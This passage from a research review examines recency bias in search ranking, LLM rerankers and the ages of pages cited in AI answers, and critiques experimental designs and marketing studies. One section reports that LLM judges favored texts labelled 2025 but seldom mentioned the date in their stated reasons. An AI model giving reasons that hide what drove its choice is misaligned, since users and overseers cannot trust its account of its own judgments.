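The age is in months, counted back from the newest document in the collection, and λ (lambda) sets how quickly the weight falls. The best values of λ in the tests were 0.01 for one ranking method, which halves the weight about every 69 months, and 0.02 for another, which halves it about every 35 months.

Suppose a ten-year-old page matches a query twice as well as a one-year-old page. The scores below leave out the first λ in the formula because it is the same for both pages.

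| Page | No time prior | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years old | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| One year old | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

With either value, the newer page moves into first place. At 0.01, being nine years newer gives it an advantage of 2.9 to 1. This is smaller than it sounds because the text score multiplies one probability for each query word. On a five-word query, the older page can make up the difference if each word is 24% more probable in it than in the newer page.

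The measured benefit was small. Li and Croft hand-picked 36 of 100 standard queries because the relevant documents were mostly recent. They used 20 to choose λ and the other 16 to test it. Average precision, a score that is higher when relevant documents are near the top, rose from 0.158 to 0.164 with one ranking method and from 0.156 to 0.158 with the other. Sorting the top 500 results purely by date lowered it to 0.118 and 0.094.

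For most of the queries Li and Croft examined, the relevant documents did not tend to be recent. For some, they came from a particular period in the past. Most of the relevant documents for "star wars", for example, could date from the Reagan era. A time prior would rank those documents lower, so a search engine needs a way to determine when to use one.

### How Google decides when freshness matters

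Google's search representative John Mueller answered "no" when asked whether Google favors fresh content, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google: We Do Not Favor Fresh Content*. The article adds an exception for news, trending topics and similar searches. Google calls its systems for such cases "query deserves freshness". Its guide to ranking systems gives the example of a search for "earthquake", which ordinarily brings back advice on preparation but may bring back news if an earthquake has just happened. Someone who searches for a newly released film probably wants reviews, not articles from the start of production.

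One way to detect these queries is to look for a sudden rise in interest. According to an account quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google checks whether news sites and blogs are writing about a topic and whether people are searching for it more. Go Fish Digital's *New Google Freshness-Based Ranking Patent* reports that Google filed a patent on this in 2013. The patent's abstract, quoted in Link Whisper's *What Is the Google Freshness Factor?*, describes comparing how often a query has come up recently with how often it comes up over a longer period. If a band's name normally accounts for one in ten million searches but accounts for one in a million this week, the ratio is 10, and users probably want something new. The patent does not show that Google uses the method in this form.

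This method would detect an earthquake more easily than a change in the passport fee. People may search for the fee at a steady rate all year, so the system has to infer from the meaning of the question that the answer can change.

To rank newer pages higher, a search engine needs a reliable date for each page. Google (2019) combines several signals, including the date visible on the page and the date in its code, because any of them can be missing or wrong. Google's advice on byline dates explains that it uses these signals to estimate when the owner published or significantly updated the page. A 2012 article with a section added in 2026 could therefore count as old or new, and a page with a new date may still contain old text.

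### Do search engines drop old pages?

Bray (2018), a software developer, argued on his blog that Google had stopped indexing older parts of the web. Google did not return his 2006 review of a Lou Reed album or a friend's 2008 post about The Clash, even when he searched for exact phrases on the right site. Bing and DuckDuckGo found both. In 2022 he reported that neither Google nor Bing could find another page, from 2015.

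Other bloggers got mixed results. In *Indeed, it seems that Google IS forgetting the old Web* (2018), Marco Fioretti described a similar problem with one of his 2006 posts on Zona-M, though he later commented that it might be partly his own fault. In *Google Losing its Memory?* (2018), another blogger searched for random phrases from five old posts that had almost no visitors, and Google found all five.

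Google replied that nobody can judge the size of its index by one or two sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: You Can't Judge Index Size By One Or Two Sites* (2018). A commenter on Bray's post, apparently from Google, wrote that the company would have expected its index to include his page. Bray marked the problem as fixed on January 1, 2023, and thanked two Google employees for finding the cause. Book and Sword's *Google Forgets the Old Web* (2024) used his case to dispute a Google employee's statement that the company does not downgrade older pages, although the problem had been fixed a year earlier.

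These cases show that Google sometimes fails to return an old page, but not that it removes pages because of their age. Bray suspected that obscure old reviews bring in too little advertising to justify the cost of indexing them. If he is right, the pages were missing because they had few links and visitors, which could also keep a new page out of the index. His two missing pages reappeared in Google within hours of his post, which linked to them and attracted many readers.

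Google leaves most of the web out of its index. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google knew of 130 trillion pages in 2016, while Google's current guide gives the size of its index as "hundreds of billions". Even allowing for the gap in time, the index holds less than 1% of the known pages, though many of those are probably duplicates. To find out whether age matters, researchers would need to check the index for a large sample of old and new pages with similar numbers of links. They would also have to avoid publishing the addresses, since a new link can put a page back in the index.

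### Language models and invented dates

Fang and colleagues tested whether language models favor newer dates when they rerank search results. They used 53 queries from a 2021 test collection and 76 from 2022. For each query, a standard word-matching search picked 100 passages, and a language model ranked them by relevance. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage. The top passage got January 1, 1926, and each passage below it got a date one year later, ending with January 1, 2025, for the last. The model then reranked the dated list in overlapping groups of ten.

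The researchers also ran the test described earlier, which uses pairs of equally relevant passages, on four of the seven models. They put the date 1980 on the passage a model first chose and 2025 on the other.

| Model | Top ten newer by (years), 2021 and 2022 queries | Average places moved, 2021 and 2022 queries | Choices reversed in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 and 4.8 | 5.0 and 5.3 | 25% |
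| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 and 3.0 | 3.6 and 3.8 | Not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 and 2.2 | 2.6 and 2.4 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 and 2.8 | 3.5 and 3.7 | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 2.1 and 2.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 and 1.4 | 1.8 and 2.0 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.8 and 1.5 | 1.9 and 2.3 | 9% |

Every model's top ten became newer on average. Each model moved at least one passage by 61 places or more, and the largest move was 95 places. Larger models usually changed less than smaller ones from the same company. Llama 3 70B was an exception, reversing 30% of its choices between highly relevant passages, compared with 24% for Llama 3 8B.

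Neighboring passages were one year apart, so a shift in years is also a shift in places. Reversing the whole list would have made the top ten 90 years newer on average. Replacing the 10th passage with the 18th, with no other change to which passages are in the top ten, makes the average 0.8 years newer. Replacing it with the 58th makes the average 4.8 years newer.

### Why reshuffling alone makes the top ten newer

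Fang and colleagues write of these averages that "any values above zero indicate that the model favours newer passages". But the top ten started with the ten oldest dates on the list, so any passage that entered from below had to be newer than the one it replaced, whatever the reason for the change.

For example, in a list of five passages dated 2021 to 2025, with the oldest first, the top two have an average date of 2021.5.

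| What the model does | Average date of the top two | Change in years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the order | 2021.5 | 0 |
| Swaps first and second place | 2021.5 | 0 |
| Swaps second and third place | 2022 | +0.5 |
| Shuffles at random (average of all possible orders) | 2023 | +1.5 |
| Reverses the list | 2024.5 | +3 |

No reordering can make the top ten older on average, so the measured shift is never negative. A model that could not read dates would therefore still seem to prefer newer passages if it shuffled the list. With 100 passages, random shuffling would make the top ten 45 years newer on average. If a model shuffled one list in ten and left the others alone, the average shift would be 4.5 years, close to the largest in the experiment.

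The significance tests do not rule this out either. They compare the average shift with zero, but the measure cannot be negative, so its average will be positive whenever the model changes anything that affects the top ten. The results also show the upper part of the list becoming newer and the lower part older. Random shuffling produces this pattern too, because it moves the average date of each part toward the average for the whole list.

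The models could have reordered the list even without dates. Their first ranking started from the word-matching search's order, and their second started from the first. A model that compares only ten passages at a time can give a different result when the starting order changes.

The pairwise test has a similar weakness. It always put the old date on the passage the model had originally chosen, so any change of choice counted as a move toward the newer date. When two passages are equally relevant, the choice may be so close that adding any text could change it.

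Reranking the list again without dates would show how much the order changes through repetition alone, and giving every passage the same date would show the effect of adding text. The most useful control would reverse the dates, so that the top passage gets 2025 and the last one 1926. If a model was only reshuffling passages, its top ten would become older by about as much as it became newer in the original test, but if it had a recency bias, the top ten would change much less. Fang and colleagues report none of these controls, so their figures combine any recency bias with ordinary instability and probably overstate the bias.

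### Experiments that swapped the dates

A later study did reverse the labels, although it tested models as judges of answers, not as rerankers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts. They labelled one text in each pair as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, asked which was better, then swapped the labels and asked again. Random changes of choice should roughly cancel out, because they are as likely to favor the old label as the new one.

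The new label still had an advantage. On factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when that text was the one labelled 2025. The difference was 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37 for Llama 3 70B. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier test of two models, also found a 30-point difference for GPT-4o.

Part of this preference may be reasonable, since a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date. This hardly applies to creative writing, where the differences ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. The models seldom mentioned the date's influence in their written reasons, and four of the six never did for creative texts.

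These results make it likely that a real preference for newer dates caused at least part of the effect in Fang and colleagues' experiment, but they don't show how much. A gap of 75 years is also much wider than the gap between the dates of most search results.

### When the newer passage is the right one

Rerankers can also give too little weight to dates. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions about current facts, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one passage from an up-to-date version of a Wikipedia article and 50 wrong ones, some outdated and others current but without the answer. All of them carried a date.

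The score for each question was essentially one divided by the rank of the correct passage, so first place gave 100% and second place 50%. The best reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, averaged 66% when the question contained words such as "most recent" and 59% when only the present tense suggested the user wanted current information. GPT-4o averaged about 50%. It ranked the correct passage in the top five for 99% of the questions that contained such words, but often not first.

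Between 84% and 98% of the wrong passages that ranked above the correct one were outdated. An and colleagues conclude that rerankers favor older passages with more matching content. But the percentage also depends on how many of the wrong passages were outdated to begin with. If 90% were, a reranker that picked among them at random would also pick outdated ones about 90% of the time.

GPT-4o thus chose newer-dated texts when the date was irrelevant and ranked outdated passages too high when the date mattered. These results are compatible, since the model may use the date to choose between two similar texts but give it too little weight when the older text matches the question's wording better.

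### Do the models of 2026 behave differently?

All the models in Fang and colleagues' experiment date from 2024 or earlier. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, but it studied how dates affect answers, not ranking. The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date. One question asked for an ice hockey player's team on July 16, 2025. The older version placed him at the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one at the Boston Bruins.

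Each version also had an invented collection date, supposedly the day it was downloaded, which had no bearing on the answer. One version's collection date matched the date in the question and the other's was a day later, and the researchers then swapped the two. When the older version had the matching date, the share of correct answers from five open models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B's share dropped from 77% to 28%.

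In the same test on 128 pages, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 fell by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Reasoning may partly explain the smaller drop, because turning it on for the open model Qwen3.5 reduced the loss from 30 points to 11. The two newer models cannot run without reasoning, so this test cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements.

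When the open models made errors, they moved toward the version whose collection date matched the question, whether the other version was dated the day after, as in the main test, or the day before. Their errors were therefore not recency bias either. The study suggests that the strongest models of 2026 are much less easily misled by an irrelevant date, but it compared only two versions of a page, so it does not show how they would order 100 search results.

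Models can also lean toward older sources. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), several models chose older scholarly papers than human authors did. The gap was widest for citations that contrast one paper with another, at 2.8 years for GPT-5.1 and 3.1 years for Gemini 2.0 Flash. One reason may be that older papers have had more time to accumulate mentions in training data.

### Hiding dates or using them selectively

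The most direct remedy for recency bias is to remove dates before a model ranks the passages. Telling a model to ignore them may not work. When Oh and colleagues told the five open models not to choose by collection date, the swap still lowered their scores by 38 to 51 points. In a separate comparison, where both versions of a page had the same real collection date, leaving that date out raised the share of correct answers by 3.5 to 15.2 points, but the gain was statistically reliable for only three of the five models.

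Without publication dates, a reranker may be unable to distinguish the current passport fee from an old one. Hiding the dates also would not completely hide a page's age, because passages contain clues such as "last year" or the name of a president.

A system can instead give dates more weight only when a question needs a current answer. An and colleagues compared several methods on their own set of questions about changing facts and on an older set whose answers rarely change. They gave the passages for the older set random dates, so any method that relied on those dates would make mistakes.

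| Ranking method | Score on changing facts | Score on stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B with its usual instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Fixed recency score added (TempRALM) | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Separate steps for meaning and time (MRAG) | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| Instruction that performed best on changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| More balanced instruction | 77.7 | 61.0 |

The fixed recency score helped with questions about changing facts but lowered performance on questions about stable ones by about 21 points. Better instructions for the reranker achieved the same improvement with almost no loss on stable facts. A language model found these instructions by examining the reranker's mistakes, rewriting the instruction and combining versions that did well on different tasks. The method doesn't require further training of the reranker, but it needs examples of both kinds of question.

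In *Re3*, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a model to combine relevance and time. It calculates one score from meaning alone and another that also includes dates, then adds them with a learned weight. The second score distinguishes questions about a particular time from those that need the latest version. If a user asks where the filmmaker Lotte Reiniger lived in 1935, the passage has to be about 1935, whenever it was written. If a user asks how many students return to a college for a second year, the latest version is usually best. The system put the right document first for 92% of the questions about a particular time, but only 65% of those that needed the latest version.

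Sorting everything by date can reduce outdated answers but make a system less accurate overall. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested this approach on 130 questions about facts that had changed. Outdated answers fell from 36% to 1%, but the system attempted only 72 of the questions, and its overall accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. The newest statements were probably often about other subjects and displaced the relevant ones. When a language model reranked the statements for recency, the system gave outdated answers to 42% of the questions, slightly more than the basic system did.

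### Searching as of a past date

A user researching a historical question may want only pages written by a certain date. Google and DuckDuckGo offer date filters, but these do not reliably exclude later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the filters with about 390 questions from a forecasting website. They set the cutoff to the day each question opened and retrieved roughly 100 pages per question.

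About a third of the pages on both search engines contained information from after the cutoff. At least one page gave a strong clue to the outcome for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page stated the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A language model graded the pages. Its grades matched those of human reviewers exactly on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the rest differed by one grade.

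Many of the pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017 passed a filter set to November 2021, although its owners added launches until 2023. Another article dated from 2016, but a box of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages had the wrong date. About 46% of pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was set to 2021, compared with 27% for 2025, probably because the older pages had had more time to change.

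Even if every page were dated correctly, today's search rankings would reflect later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The top results featured material that would probably not have been prominent before the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. Dated snapshots solve the problem of changed text, but if a system uses today's search engine to choose among them, later events still affect the ranking.

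Developers can also build the target date into first-stage retrieval, so that suitable old pages reach the reranker. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) trains a retrieval model to rank documents from a chosen period higher. On a standard set of search tests, the best target period for each test was mostly the one in which researchers had created it. A retrieval system that always targets the present would therefore do worse on some of the tests.

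### Spreading results over time

A search engine could also reserve some top places for older pages. Google already applies a similar rule to websites, generally showing no more than two pages from the same site among its top results. For a question about how opinions of a law have changed, a search engine might reserve places for pages from before the law passed, from its first years and from the present. None of the ranking experiments above tested such a rule.

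Retrieving pages from several periods could do harm when only one version of a fact is correct. Oh and colleagues asked five open models about a date when only the older of two versions of a Wikipedia page existed. The models answered correctly 15 to 31 percentage points more often when they saw only that version than when they saw both. An AI system that retrieves pages from several periods would therefore need to work out which period the question is about.

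## How old are the pages that AI answers cite?

When people ask for product recommendations, AI systems mostly cite pages a few months old. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, compared three AI systems with Google's ordinary search results. They used 100 questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars, all asking for rankings, and collected up to ten web addresses per question from each system.

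| | Electronics: median age | Electronics: pages with a date | Cars: median age | Cars: pages with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 93% | 148 days | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93% | 162 days | 73% |
| Perplexity | 90 days | 63% | 217 days | 43% |
| Google results | 130 days | 62% | 493 days | 44% |

All three AI systems cited newer pages than Google returned. For every system, the median page age was at least twice as high for cars as for electronics.

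### Pages without a date

Chen and colleagues looked for publication and update dates in each page's code and visible text, and used the publication date if they found both. A 2022 buying guide updated last week would count as a page from 2022 if it gave both dates, but as a week old if it gave only the update date.

The medians exclude undated pages, which makes some much less certain than others. For electronics, Google returned 941 pages, of which 579 had a date. The true median is the age of the 471st newest page. If all the undated pages were older than the dated ones, the true median would be at the 81st percentile of the dated pages' ages, and if they were all newer, it would be at the 19th. For Claude, the same calculation gives a range from the 46th to the 54th percentile. For cars, more than half of the pages from Google and Perplexity had no date, so their true medians could be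 almost any age.

The missing dates may also bias the comparison. News and review sites usually date their articles, but many shops and manufacturers do not date their product pages. In another set of electronics questions, Chen and colleagues found that independent media supplied 65% of Claude's sources but only 41% of Google's. The real age gap is smaller than the table suggests if Google's undated pages are mostly current product pages, and larger if they are mostly old forum threads.

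The researchers tried to correct for this with a freshness score. Each dated page scores 1 divided by one more than its age in days, and they multiply the average by the share of pages with a date. A page from today scores 1, one from yesterday 0.5 and one from 99 days ago 0.01, so the result depends mostly on pages from the past few days. Undated pages in effect score 0, as if they were infinitely old. GPT-4o came first on this score for electronics, although Claude's median page was about 18 days newer.

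### New citations, older knowledge

The information in an answer can differ in age from the pages it cites, because a model can also use what it learned in training. Chen and colleagues tested how much GPT-4o relied on that knowledge. They gave it excerpts from web pages and asked it to rank either well-known products, such as SUVs, or lesser-known businesses, such as family law firms in Toronto. Then they changed the excerpts or the instructions and measured how many places each item moved on average.

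| Change | Well-known | Lesser-known |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts in a different order | 2.30 | 4.15 |
| Excerpts in a different order, with an instruction to use only the excerpts | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| Two names swapped throughout the excerpts | 2.60 | 4.63 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies mainly on prior knowledge for well-known products and on the retrieved text for lesser-known businesses. The name swap is weak evidence for this. If a model followed the excerpts exactly, the two swapped items would trade places and the others would stay where they were. For a randomly chosen pair, the average movement would be about 0.7 places, however long the list is. Both name-swap results are far higher than that but only slightly above the results for reordering the excerpts, so most of the movement probably reflects unstable rankings.

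On average, 16% of the names in GPT-4o's rankings of well-known products did not appear in any retrieved excerpt. In the SUV rankings, Toyota was missing from the excerpts 6% of the time and Infiniti 73% of the time. An answer can therefore cite a page from last month while recommending a car that comes only from the model's training data. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may rely less on training data.

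### Half-lives on four Chinese platforms

In a larger study, *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the Chinese platforms Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. They asked each of 614 questions three times on the web and app versions of each platform and obtained 160,860 usable citation records. The researchers work for a company in this field and collected the answers with Aidso, a tool for monitoring AI search, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

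They fitted a curve in which the number of citations halves each time page age increases by a fixed number of days. This half-life describes the ages of cited pages, not how long pages stay online. It was about 39 days for highly time-sensitive questions and 68 days for the least time-sensitive ones.

On the first curve, citations halve every 39 days, or 9.4 times a year, so year-old pages would get about 1/660 as many citations as new ones. With a half-life of 68 days, they would get about 1/41 as many.

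| Questions | Fitted half-life | Citations to year-old pages per 1,000 to new pages | Observed median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly time-sensitive | 39 days | 1.5 | 18 days |
| Least time-sensitive | 68 days | 24 | 101 days |

These figures compare numbers of citations without accounting for how many relevant pages of each age exist, so they do not show how likely an individual page is to be cited.

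The curves also fit poorly. If citation frequency halved at a constant rate, the half-life would equal the median age, but the observed medians were 18 and 101 days. For highly time-sensitive questions, the curve puts 41% of citations within the first 30 days, while Zhen and colleagues counted 61%. For the least time-sensitive questions, it underestimates the number of older pages. Extended to ten years, the 68-day curve implies that a page is cited about 14 quadrillion times less often than a new one. The data cannot support the resulting claim that AI answers practically never cite anything from 2016.

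The difference in page age between the groups depends on how the researchers sorted the questions. They had written about 20 questions for each level of time sensitivity. Among these questions, a page cited for a highly time-sensitive question was newer than one cited for a question in the least sensitive group in about 76% of random pairs. When they instead sorted the whole dataset by patterns in the questions' wording, the figure was about 60%.

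Even on the same website, the pages cited for highly time-sensitive questions were about 45 days newer on average. This suggests that the platforms cite newer pages when the question calls for them, which is different from recency bias.

A question's time sensitivity affected the age of cited pages most in DeepSeek and Doubao. In DeepSeek's web version, the typical cited page was 55 days old for highly time-sensitive questions and 181 days old for the least sensitive ones. Yuanbao cited the oldest pages overall. These comparisons are uncertain because only about 63% of the citation records had a usable date, and some platforms supplied dates less often than others.

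Results from a platform's website may not apply to its app. When the web and app versions of Qwen were asked the same question, an average of only 1.4% of all the addresses they cited appeared in both answers. For DeepSeek, the overlap was 41%.

### Counts from marketing companies

Companies that sell search-marketing services have published counts of millions of citations. *New Study* (Law, July 2025) used Ahrefs data on 17 million cited web addresses. The pages cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot had an average age of 1,064 days, or nearly three years.

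That is much older than the 62 to 217 days in Chen and colleagues' study, partly because the questions differed and partly because Law reports means instead of medians. If nine pages are 60 days old and one is ten years old, the median is 60 days but the mean is 419.

Law's text gives the average age of Google's ordinary results as 1,432 days, but the table gives 1,416 and lists 1,432 for AI Overviews, the AI answers at the top of Google's results page. According to the table, the pages cited in AI Overviews were slightly older on average than the ordinary results. The age gap between pages cited by the other AI systems and Google's results shrinks from 352 days to 138 when Law counts from the last update instead of first publication, evidently because many of the older pages in Google's results had been updated more recently.

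Linehan's later Ahrefs post, *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*, reports a median age of about 500 days for ordinary web pages cited by ChatGPT. Linehan compares this with Law's figure of 958 days and suggests that ChatGPT's citations have become younger, but Law's figure is a mean, so comparing it with a median cannot establish that. The post dates its data to February 2025, probably a misprint, since it describes the July 2025 study as earlier.

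*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026) examines citations in AI answers to questions about business software. The study was done for Discovered Labs, a company that measures visibility in AI answers. The median age of cited pages was 5.1 months for Claude, 6.0 for Google's AI Overviews, 7.8 for Gemini and 8.0 for ChatGPT. The medians differed more for pages listing prices, at 3.3 months for Claude and 14 for ChatGPT. The age analysis covers 101,063 citations with usable dates, about 5% of the 2 million the company collected.

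### Medicine, science, law and history

In medicine, AI systems cite much older sources. In March 2026, De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues asked free chatbots for articles on aflatoxins (poisons produced by molds), hospital sanitation and human papillomavirus vaccination (*Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, 2026). The median publication year was 2020 for ChatGPT and 2022 for Grok. A quarter of ChatGPT's references dated from 2011 or earlier.

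The articles that AI tools find can be about as old as those from an ordinary database search. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, searched for research on a type of pacemaker treatment for heart failure. The median age of the articles, measured from a reference date, was 3.2 years for ChatGPT-5 and 3.4 years for PubMed, the standard medical database. Among the specialized AI tools, Elicit and Consensus returned slightly newer articles (a median of 2.9 years for each), and Scite returned older ones (4.4 years).

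*DeepER-Med* (2026) found that about 34% of the studies OpenAI's Deep Research retrieved for medical questions were from the past five years, compared with about 45% for the researchers' own system. Google's AI search returned a larger share of recent studies than either, but more of its references were impossible to trace.

In science generally, whether AI leads researchers to newer or older work depends on how they use it. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed 246 million views and downloads of papers on the preprint site arXiv. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing, visitors from Bing reached more books and newer papers, relative to visitors from Google. Scientists who adopted language models also cited work that was 0.38 years newer on average, but they may have changed their topics or reading habits at the same time, so the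 difference can't be attributed to AI alone.

By contrast, models working mainly from memory chose older papers than human authors did in *Citing Less Critically*, where they filled in citations that the researchers had removed from 1,746 papers on language technology. When human authors contrasted their work with earlier research, the papers they cited were only 2.25 years old on average. A search tool can find a paper from last month, but a model without one has to rely on papers in its training data.

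Evidence on the ages of sources in law and history is scarcer. Zhen and colleagues included legal questions and found that government sites supplied 14.7% of the citations for these, compared with 1% to 4% for most consumer subjects, but they did not report page ages by field. The results for phones are a poor guide to legal or historical questions, because a legal answer may need both this year's statute and a decades-old court ruling, and a question about a 1990s election may need newspaper reports from that time.

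### Why young citations do not establish recency bias

Most of the web studies above use commercial questions. New pages on these topics are plentiful and often more relevant than older ones, so we should expect AI answers to cite many new pages even without recency bias.

Google's results also come from a ranking system, which may place older pages higher because they have collected more links. The age gap between the pages Google returns and those an AI system cites could therefore arise because Google favors older pages, because the AI system favors newer ones, or both.

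In Chen and colleagues' test of 1,000 consumer questions, the sites GPT-4o cited overlapped with Google's top ten by only 4% on average. Seer Interactive's *Study*, which covers 7,683 cited pages, found that 78% of Gemini's were last updated within a year, compared with 65% of Perplexity's. Seer, a marketing agency, attributes such gaps to the kinds of content each system cites, such as online marketplaces or reference pages, rather than to a general preference for recent material.

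Linehan's data provide a partial baseline because they include pages that ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite. Among ordinary search results, the uncited pages were much younger than the cited ones. Among news results, the cited pages were younger, with a median age of about 200 days, compared with 300 for the uncited ones. Linehan suggests that ChatGPT uses age to choose between equally relevant news articles, but she compared only the articles' titles.

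These comparisons have large gaps. Only 34% of the cited search results and 49% of the uncited ones had a publication date. ChatGPT cited 88% of the search results, so the uncited group was small and may have been unusual. The baseline includes only pages that ChatGPT retrieved, so it can't be used to tell whether the search itself left out older ones.

Comparing pages from the same website removes some of the differences between sites, but the effect of age remains unclear. Chen and Koudas found only a weak association between page age and citations. In Moore and Dunne's study, older pages received more citations than newer ones before April 2026 but fewer during April. The pattern before April may be partly due to pages published near the end of the six-month study having less time to collect citations.

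Researchers have a complete baseline only when they know every source a system could have used. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) did this by giving three AI tools the same 102 articles related to the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that can bring thunderstorms to western Europe. The articles' median publication year was 2015.

| Tool | Median year of cited articles |
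|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 2012 |
| NotebookLM (Google) | 2016 |
| Claude | 2017 |

Codex favored older articles, while Claude cited a larger share of newer articles than of older ones. However, Codex cited only 27 of the articles, and Claude cited 79, so Claude's median could not differ much from the collection's. The articles also differed in relevance. Still, the result shows that AI tools given the same material do not all favor newer sources.

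### A study that could settle the question

A better study would first find the relevant pages of every age, whether or not an AI system had cited them. The table shows why, using invented numbers.

| Subject and page age | Relevant pages available | Pages cited | Share cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, recent | 160 | 40 | 25% |
| Phones, older | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Local history, recent | 50 | 20 | 40% |
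| Local history, older | 150 | 30 | 20% |

Recent pages receive 80% of the citations in answers about phones and 40% in answers about local history. Relative to the number of pages available, however, only the history answers favor recent pages, citing them at twice the rate of older ones.

Di Febo and colleagues' cardiology study offers a way to build such a baseline. They pooled the articles from all five search tools with 59 references from systematic reviews. Three specialists then graded each article's relevance without knowing where it had come from. The specialists could not add articles, so the pool left out anything that both the tools and the reviews had missed. This could matter a great deal, since all five tools missed 26 of the 59 review references.

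For web pages, researchers could combine results from several search engines and AI systems with pages that specialists found by hand. They would need questions from shopping, medicine, law and history, some with changing answers and some with stable ones. They should also record which pages AI crawlers cannot open, so that they do not mistake blocking for a ranking preference.

Researchers should also check dates by hand and record publication and update dates separately. If a page has no date, its first snapshot in the Wayback Machine shows the latest it could have gone online. Graders should judge, without seeing the date, whether the text answers the question correctly today. Researchers could then compare how often each system cites older and newer pages with the same grade.

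If a system cited older pages less often on stable questions, the cause might be their wording, their websites or their position in the search results rather than their age. To isolate the effect of the date, researchers would put copies of the pages in a private index, connect a model to it and swap the dates, as in the controlled experiments on ranking. Unless an AI company gave them access, outsiders could run this test only on a system they had built themselves, because they cannot replace the index behind a commercial product.

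## How much of the cited material was written for AI search, or by AI?

Many companies now write or change web pages so that AI answers will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). Common advice is to add a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a summary box, the author's name and structured data (labels in a page's code that tell software what the page contains). Site owners also increasingly use AI to write the text. Nearly all AI-written pages date from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they add to the recent material that AI systems can cite.

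No one has a good count of how many cited pages were written for AI search. A page's text seldom shows why it was written, and even an FAQ format isn't proof, because websites had FAQ pages long before chatbots. The available research covers the narrower questions of whether generative engine optimization (GEO) works and how many cited pages AI wrote.

### Where the advice came from

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term and ran early experiments. For each of 1,000 test questions, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of Google's top five results and had it write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

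The main score is roughly a page's share of the words in the answer. A sentence counts toward the page it cites, and sentences near the top count for more.

| Change to the page | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 |
| Smoother writing | 24.7 |
| Citations added | 24.6 |
| More words from the question added | 17.7 |

Adding quotations raised the score by 41%. Repeating words from the question, an old trick for ranking higher in search engines, lowered it.

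The pages in an answer share a fixed amount of visibility, so one page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page Google ranked fifth gained 115% and the page ranked first lost 30%. If every website followed the advice equally well, the average page would gain nothing.

Some of these changes could also make pages less reliable. In one example, the rewritten page claimed, without a source, that the use of robots had risen 70% over the past decade. A language model that has to add statistics may invent them.

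The experiments began after Google had found the five pages, so they could not test whether rewriting a page makes it easier to find. A follow-up on Perplexity had the same limit because the researchers uploaded the pages as files.

Later researchers automated the rewriting. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes software that identifies which content an AI system favors and rewrites pages to match. For online shopping, *E-GEO* (2025) found that an automatically improved instruction for rewriting product text beat all fifteen handwritten rules. But Chen and Koudas cite a 2025 benchmark, C-SEO Bench, which found that most such methods had no effect or did harm, while ordinary search optimization still worked.

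### Does the advice work on live answers?

To test the advice outside the laboratory, Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days in 2026. Most of the questions were about US home internet service, and the rest were about software for architecture and construction firms.

They compared pages only with other pages on the same website, because comparisons between websites can be badly misleading. Suppose a popular website has FAQ blocks on 80 of its 100 pages, and an obscure one has them on 20 of its 100. Every page on the popular site gets 10 citations and every page on the obscure site gets 2, with or without an FAQ block. Across both sites, pages with a block average 8.4 citations and pages without one average 3.6, even though the blocks have no effect.

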